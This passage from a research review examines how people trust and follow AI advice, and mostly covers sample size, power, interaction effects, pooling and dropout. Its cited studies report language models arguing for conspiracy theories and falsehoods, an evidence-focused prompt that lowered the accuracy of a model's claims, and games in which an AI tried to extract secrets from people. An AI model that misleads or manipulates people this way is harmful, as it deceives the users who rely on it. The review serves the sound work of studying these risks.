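| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More errors lowered the bids by 6 cents, while the tool's record alone would justify a drop of 20 cents. People who had seen only one error bid far too little, which looks like underreliance. But they may have bid low because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and doubted their skill, or because they disliked gambling. Errors on easy diagrams did not clearly lower bids more than errors on hard ones, although the researchers had expected them to.

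Earlier research on how people lose trust in a system after it makes confident errors used simpler systems. Anthis and colleagues cite work by Dhuliawala and colleagues, who tracked how trust recovered after a system recommended wrong answers to multiple-choice math and trivia questions.

Errors reduced reliance both in Dietvorst and colleagues' work on algorithm aversion and in the first advisor experiment, but more reliance remained in the advisor experiment. The difference may come from how participants made their choices. In Dietvorst and colleagues' work, they chose in advance whose forecasts would determine their pay. The students in the advisor experiment heard the advisor's argument before deciding, often about a question on which they had no strong opinion.

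### Beliefs that remain after a correction

People who stop trusting a chatbot may still believe what it told them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether corrections remove false beliefs that an AI has instilled. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. They rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

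The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points. Participants then read that the AI might have given them false information, and GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one in a new conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, which used ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and the correction lowered it by 15.4, to about 3 points below its starting level.

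Costello and colleagues conclude that the corrections more than reversed the increase in belief the AI had caused, which is true relative to people's starting beliefs. But participants whose AI argued against the theory from the beginning ended about 12 points below their starting belief in the first experiment and 13 in the second. People whom the AI misled and then corrected finished roughly 6 and 10 points more inclined to believe the theory than people it had never misled. Some of the false belief may have survived, or the correction may have been weaker because it addressed particular claims instead of the whole theory.

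All the ratings came from a single session. People had just confirmed in writing that they understood they had probably seen false claims, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The correction was also an unusually thorough, point-by-point rebuttal. Someone who later finds a web page that contradicts a chatbot gets much less help than that.

Older psychological research suggests the effects may be weaker outside the laboratory. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reviews evidence for the "continued influence effect", in which false claims keep shaping people's reasoning after a retraction. Corrections work better when they offer an alternative explanation. The conversations may have worked so well because they could do this, for instance by explaining that the trails behind aircraft are condensation.

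False beliefs from a chatbot can last at least a week. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot that interviewed people as witnesses induced false memories on 36.4% of the measured items, and the figure was 36.8% a week later. The result doesn't establish how long a correction would last.

### Trust in AI generally

Being misled did not make people trust AI less in the conspiracy experiments, but they rated their trust before learning that the AI had misled them. In the first experiment, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the AI argued for the theory and by 0.37 after it argued against it. This difference is small, fell just short of significance in the second experiment, and is reversed in the paper's pooled analysis of all four. The rise in trust shows that undetected errors need not reduce it,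 much as in the advisor experiments without feedback.

When people notice an AI's failure, they may wrongly assume that other AIs have the same flaw. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites research in which an AI's failure lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's failure lowered their opinion of other humans. Biswas and colleagues describe a similar "one bad apple" effect, in which the poor performance of one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. This could lead people to rely too little on good systems.

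People's impressions of the AI also carried over between tasks in the researchers' own experiment. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. The researchers treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict because the same AI did all three tasks, and its record on one is at least some evidence about the others.

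Outside the laboratory, many people say that errors have not changed their trust in AI. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), participants described how a language model's invented facts had affected their trust. About 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss, but only two people said they used such models less. Some were reacting to an example in the survey itself, and one wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT. These reactions may not last. The students who called the always-wrong advisor unreliable still mostly followed its advice.

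Measuring lasting trust requires following people for longer. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Among the 992 who completed the study, ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose from day to day, and people followed more of its advice. This happened whether or not the chatbot used personal information about them. By the end, people also found it somewhat more acceptable to seek advice from chatbots in general.

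Almost 10% of participants dropped out after starting, and people who disliked the advice may have been more likely to leave, which would exaggerate the rise. After the last conversation, the researchers counted how many impossible suggestions people accepted from an AI in a task about unusual uses for a household object. They did this only once, so they couldn't tell whether five days of advice had made people less critical.

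The researchers did not plant or reveal errors in the daily conversations, so the rise in advice uptake shows what can happen when participants see no errors. Revealing an error on the third day to a random half of participants would have tested whether trust falls and whether two more days of ordinary advice restore it.

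## What larger samples show about small effects and subgroups

Many of the results so far come from groups of 40 to 100 people. Groups of that size can show that feedback or a planted error makes a large difference, but they easily miss a change of a few percentage points. Larger samples can measure small average effects precisely, but showing that an effect differs between younger and older users takes far larger ones. Some weaknesses of these experiments would remain at any sample size.

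### How many people a study needs

A study's power is the probability that it will give a statistically significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which leaves a one in five chance of missing an effect of that size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the study would detect with the chosen power.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a warning changes how often people follow a wrong answer. With *n* people in each of two groups and a follow rate of about *p*, the difference between the groups has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to pass that line, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. Setting the effect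 *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* per group = 2 × 2.8² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

| Change to detect | People per group if about 20% follow | People per group if about 50% follow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 256 | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,024 | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 25,600 | 40,000 |

The first advisor experiment by Jones and colleagues had about 40 people per group. An experiment with groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about 32 percentage points or more when rates are near 50%. The always-right advisor persuaded 95% of people and the half-right one 80%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.086). The same two groups did differ significantly in how far their confidence moved (p = 0.026), because a rating from 0 to 100 carries more information than a yes-or-no answer.

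Detecting a very large effect takes few participants. Only 24 people heard an advisor argue for a falsehood in the last conversation after it had been right in all the earlier ones, and that was enough to show that it persuaded people far more often than expected by chance.

### Comparing effects between groups

Researchers often want to know whether a warning helps some people more than others. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why this is so much harder. Suppose *N* people take part, half of them see a warning, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The warning's average effect is the difference between two averages of *N*/2 people each, so its standard error is

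√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*.

Now suppose half the participants are young and half are old. The interaction effect is the warning's effect on the young minus its effect on the old. It combines four averages of *N*/4 people each, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*.

The standard error of the difference in effect between the two age groups is twice that of the average effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference between the groups therefore takes four times the total sample needed to detect an average effect of the same size, or sixteen times if the difference is half as large as the average effect. For example, if 20% of people follow a wrong answer, detecting a 5-point average effect takes about 2,000 people in total, a 5-point difference between the age groups about 8,200, and a 2.5-point difference about 33,000.

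The multiplier of sixteen depends on Gelman's assumption that a treatment's effect varies moderately between groups, say from 15 in one to 25 in the other. If a warning worked only on young people, the difference between groups would be twice the average effect, and the original sample would be large enough. In an intermediate case from the research-methods blog Data Colada, a researcher who has found an effect with 100 people needs 800 in a second study to show that the effect is 70% smaller under a new condition.

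In an earlier post, Gelman (2018) considered 1,000 studies, each with 80% power to detect an average effect twice as large as the interaction. About 100 of them would find a significant interaction, and those 100 would overstate its size more than threefold on average, because only unusually high estimates pass the significance threshold.

Researchers sometimes skip the interaction test and infer that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other, which Data Colada calls bad reasoning. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports a test of interventions against misinformation in three countries. On one measure, the chatbot's effect was 0.097 standard deviations in the first country, 0.095 in the second and 0.086 in the third. Only the first effect was significant, so a reader who looked only at significance would conclude that the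 chatbot worked in just one country. Significance differed because the first comparison had about 2,200 participants, while the others had roughly 700 and 900.

### The film questions reconsidered

The film-question experiments therefore couldn't settle whether access to AI weakens the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know". In Study 4, which had 853 participants, the interaction had a standard error of 0.043, so the minimum detectable effect was 2.8 × 0.043, or about 12 percentage points. But among people without AI, money raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by only 4 to 9 points. Even if AI had eliminated that effect, Study 3 would have had about a 56% chance of detecting the difference, and Studies 2 and 4 about 20% each.

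Marcoccia and colleagues chose their sample size in advance, aiming for 95% power to detect an interaction that is "small" by a common statistical convention (f² = 0.02). Given how much suspension varied between their participants, an interaction of that size is roughly 14 to 18 points, well above the whole effect of money.

Combining the three studies gives a more precise estimate. Marcoccia and colleagues did not combine them, so the calculation here is new. Each study's estimate is weighted by one divided by its squared standard error.

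| Study | Interaction | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.034 | 0.034 | 44% |
| 3 | −0.028 | 0.042 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.043 | 27% |
| Pooled | −0.02 | 0.023 | |

The 95% interval for the pooled estimate runs from −6 to 2 points. The effect of money on people without AI, pooled the same way, is about 6 points. So AI access may have cancelled that effect, left it unchanged or slightly strengthened it. Pooling assumes that all three studies estimate the same quantity, although they differed in whether they asked for confidence ratings, reminded people of the money and showed the advice automatically.

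Pooling gives a clearer result for accuracy, which money raised by about 5 points more among people with AI than among people without it (2 to 8). Accuracy varied less between participants than suspension did, so the same number of people gave a more precise estimate. Marcoccia and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison, but it supports their view that money made people more careful with the AI's advice in particular.

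### False alarms and exaggerated effects

Researchers who test many subgroups are likely to find differences that don't exist. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Before analysing trust in AI search, Li and Aral checked whether their six randomly assigned groups differed in 51 background characteristics, and found significant differences in 4. Because the groups were assigned at random, these differences are due to chance. If the checks were independent, chance would produce four or more significant differences about a quarter of the time.

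Li and Aral also estimated the effects of four design features on trust and willingness to share, separately for nine search topics. Of these 72 estimates, three or four would be significant by chance if the features had no effect. They found many more, so most of the significant effects are probably real, but it is hard to know which. For example, links significantly raised trust on police oversight, inflation and jobs replaced by AI, but not on the other six topics. Without a direct comparison between topics, this isn't evidence that links matter more for inflation than for vaccines.

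Researchers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each test. With 20 tests, a simple correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25%, but keeping the same statistical power then takes nearly twice as many people.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. Suppose a warning lowers the follow rate on wrong answers by 5 points, from about 20% to 15%, and researchers test it with 100 people per group. The result will be statistically significant only if the estimated drop is at least 11 points, which happens about 14% of the time. The average significant estimate is 14 points, nearly three times the true effect.

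Preregistration helps if researchers publish their results regardless of what they find. Large gains in small groups, such as the 32 points from coloured highlighting in the SUV experiment, are still likely to shrink when researchers repeat the study with more people.

### What 77,000 participants made possible

The largest study of conversational AI's influence on people had about 50 times as many participants as a typical experiment on reliance on wrong AI answers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, led by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models that argued for an assigned position, and rated the statement again. The study covered 707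 issues. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further toward the model's position than people who had no such conversation.

With so many participants, the researchers could measure very small effects. Giving the model personal information about the participant made it 0.43 points more persuasive (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). In the institute's trial of personal advice, with 2,302 people, Luettgau and colleagues estimated that personal information raised advice-following by 4 points (interval 0.2 to 8). The studies measured different outcomes, so the estimates don't conflict, but the larger study's interval is about 18 times narrower. It rules out the large gain in political persuasion that many people had feared from this kind of personalisation.

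The sample was also large enough to detect interactions between instruction and model. An instruction to use facts and evidence increased persuasion by 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive, and the increase was significantly larger for GPT-4.5 and a newer version of GPT-4o than for an older version. The same instruction reduced the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims rated accurate in fact-checking from 78% to 62%.

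Hackenburg and colleagues gained some of their precision by adjusting for each person's rating before the conversation, which removes much of the variation between people. If ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, this adjustment increases precision as much as nearly tripling the sample would.

However, the study measured persuasion, not overreliance. Opinions on tax or immigration have no agreed correct answer, and someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The results therefore don't show how often people follow wrong answers, or whether personal information makes them do so more often. Other large trials at the institute also had different aims. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports nearly 100,000 participants in the institute's research, including 16,000 who played games in which an AI tried to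 extract secrets from them and 3,500 who talked with an AI over a month.

### What more people cannot fix

Recruiting more people makes an estimate more precise for the questions in the study, but not for other questions. Suppose a warning's effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points. An average over six randomly chosen questions then has a standard error of about 4 points (10/√6), even if a million people answer them. With 707 questions it would be 0.4 points. Differences between questions can matter more than differences between people. In its analysis of all answers, *The Decision to Verify* found practically no remaining variation in accuracy between participants, but some between its six questions.

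Asking each person more questions helps less than it seems to, because answers from the same person resemble one another. If 1,000 people each answer ten questions and the correlation between a person's answers is 0.2, the 10,000 answers provide as much information about an average as about 3,600 independent answers would (10,000/(1 + 9 × 0.2)).

The number of AI models in a study can also limit the precision of its estimates. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much persuasiveness rises with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. Across models that companies had tuned in their own ways, the estimate was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The interval was wide because the study included only a few such models, even though it had tens of thousands of participants.

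Splitting a sample between models makes differences between them harder to detect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 80 people talked with each of five models in each condition. In the condition with subtle persuasion, the models' success rates ranged from 29% to 51%, but no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. With 80 people per model, a single comparison can reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more, so the models may still differ a lot in how well they persuade.

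Dropout can bias a study of any size. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gave 3,793 British and American adults scenarios that tend to provoke errors of judgment. In one, they imagined being a taxi driver who took the more reliable of two routes to the airport. Half read that the passenger caught the flight, and half read that a delay on the road made the passenger miss it. Bad luck raised the share of people who switched to the worse route by 32 percentage points among those without AI, compared with 10 points among those who had to message a chatbot before answering. But 94% of the people without AI finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to use the chatbot. In another group, whose chatbot encouraged reflection instead of giving answers, 65% finished.

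Uneven dropout can make a chatbot look helpful when it has no effect. Suppose, for example, that half of all participants are careful and answer 80% of questions correctly, the other half are careless and answer 40% correctly, and the chatbot changes neither rate. Only careless people drop out, and they make up 6% of the group without AI and 30% of the group with it. Average accuracy among those who remain will be 61% without AI and 69% with it. Having ten times as many participants would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the false benefit. Dropout probably can't explain a gap as large as the one in the taxi scenario, but it could create or hide smaller effects. In the persuasion study, only 2% to 4% of participants dropped out after assignment, and the main results held when the researchers assumed that those people had not changed their minds.

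A large panel also doesn't necessarily represent the public. BIT notes that its sample leaves out people who are offline and people who don't like answering surveys. Both groups might respond to a chatbot differently.

A large sample can also make a tiny difference statistically significant when the comparison isn't fair. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), the month-long trial, people who discussed emotional issues with an AI ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. The difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to these topics, so the groups may have differed from the start. A larger sample also won't remove the error if people overstate how often they follow advice.

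### Rare and severe harms

Harms that affect very few people are hard to detect from average effects. In the personal-advice trial, no participant reported seeing harmful or distressing content. When none of *n* people experiences something, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Here that is 3/2,302, or about one person in 770, for a chatbot with an extra safety filter.

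Even fairly common harms are hard to compare between groups. In each group, 6% to 8% of participants reported worsening depression or anxiety. If the nine groups were equal in size, the group that talked about hobbies had about 256 people, and the trial could reliably detect a difference between it and everyone else only if that difference was at least nearly 5 percentage points. A rise from 7% to 9% would probably have gone undetected.

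Randomised trials soon become impractical for rarer harms. Researchers would need about 240,000 people per group to detect a doubling from 1 in 10,000 people to 2 in 10,000 (taking *p* as the average of the two rates). Gausen lists alternatives that include monitoring real chat logs and adversarial testing by experts, though neither gives a comparison group as good as a randomised one.

### Multiplying by a billion

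Small effects can matter when many people use the same system. A 1-percentage-point effect on a billion people changes the outcome for 10 million of them, if all of them face the decision and respond like the people in the study.

For overreliance, the calculation must also account for how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a billion people each ask a chatbot one health question, and it gives a wrong answer to 5% of them. A change in wording that lowers the share of those people who follow the wrong answer by 1 percentage point would prevent 500,000 people from adopting an error, not 10 million. That is still a large benefit from a change that costs almost nothing, if the change doesn't make people reject many right answers. AI companies can apply such changes to everyone at once, and people may see AI answers without asking for them. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 Google searches in seven countries,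 51% of the health searches returned an AI summary.

Multiplying an effect by the size of a population overstates the total when some of those people never receive the advice. In its survey around the 2024 British election, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that 32% of chatbot users had asked for information relevant to their vote. Applying an effect measured in those conversations to all chatbot users would overstate the total about threefold. In the hospital trial *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the 5,828 visits for which they had free access. Those who used it were more often young, male, employed and visiting for the first time, so the effect on them may not apply to other patients.

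Low use also makes effects harder to detect. If the chatbot changed some outcome by 10 points among its users, offering it to everyone would change the average by only 1.7 points. Detecting the smaller change takes about 34 times as many people as detecting a 10-point change.

Laboratory conversations may also differ from the ones people choose to have. Those in the persuasion study averaged nine minutes, and AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* says it is unclear whether people would hold such long, detailed political discussions outside a survey. A month after the conversations, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

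Finally, scaling an estimate up to a large population also scales up its uncertainty. If 10 million people had a conversation like those in the personal-advice trial, the trial's interval implies that personal information would lead between 20,000 and 800,000 more of them to say they had followed the advice. A headline that gave only the middle figure of 400,000 would make the estimate seem far more precise than it is.

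### Age, education and experience with AI

Comparing how often two groups follow AI advice is simpler than testing whether a warning affects them differently, because it involves only two averages. The personal-advice trial could reliably detect a difference of about 5 or 6 points between two equal halves of its participants. Li and Aral had a larger sample, but they measured trust in AI search instead. Other studies, such as *The Decision to Verify* and *AI Knows Best?* (2025), measured errors, but with far fewer people.

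| Characteristic | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Younger people more often said they had followed personal advice (Luettgau and colleagues) | Self-report, and the interval nearly includes zero |
| Education | No clear difference in following advice (Luettgau and colleagues), but graduates trusted AI search more (Li and Aral) | Trust is not the same as following |
| Experience with AI | Experienced users more often said they had followed advice (Luettgau and colleagues), and frequent users trusted AI search more (Li and Aral) | People who trust AI may use it more |
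| Knowledge of chatbots | More knowledgeable people were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong (*The Decision to Verify*) | 199 participants |
| Expertise in the task | Tutors were wrong less often than online participants after a wrong AI suggestion (*AI Knows Best?*) | About 50 people of each kind per condition |

The results for age and experience are only suggestive, because Luettgau and colleagues examined several characteristics at once and these two only just passed their threshold. Religious belief was a much clearer predictor of following advice. The lack of a clear difference by education doesn't show that education makes no difference. Li and Aral had particularly little data on older people, with only about 74 people aged 65 or over in each of the six groups.

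*AI Knows Best?* comes closer to measuring overreliance. When the AI gave only a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 76%. When it gave only written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly, but this doesn't show that reasoning removes the advantage of expertise. With about 50 people on each side of the comparison, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more, and the gap with labels was 10 points.

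Li and Aral also report that links raised trust more among people without a college degree. The average effect of links was only 0.09 points on their seven-point scale. Judging by the uncertainty in that estimate, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two equal halves of the sample only if it was at least about 0.23 points, which would require links to raise trust by about 0.2 points in one half and not at all in the other. The difference by education may be real, but the estimate is probably too large.

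None of these results shows that one group is worse at telling right advice from wrong, since people who follow more wrong answers may also follow more right ones. Shaw and Nave's findings on trust and intelligence are also limited evidence of how age or education affects reliance.

Firmer answers require large but feasible samples. If people follow about 60% of wrong answers, detecting a 5-point difference between younger and older people takes about 3,100 participants who each see one wrong answer. Testing whether a warning lowers that rate by 5 points more in one age group than in the other takes about 12,300. The experiment on index funds, with about 3,700 people, was large enough for the first comparison but not the second.
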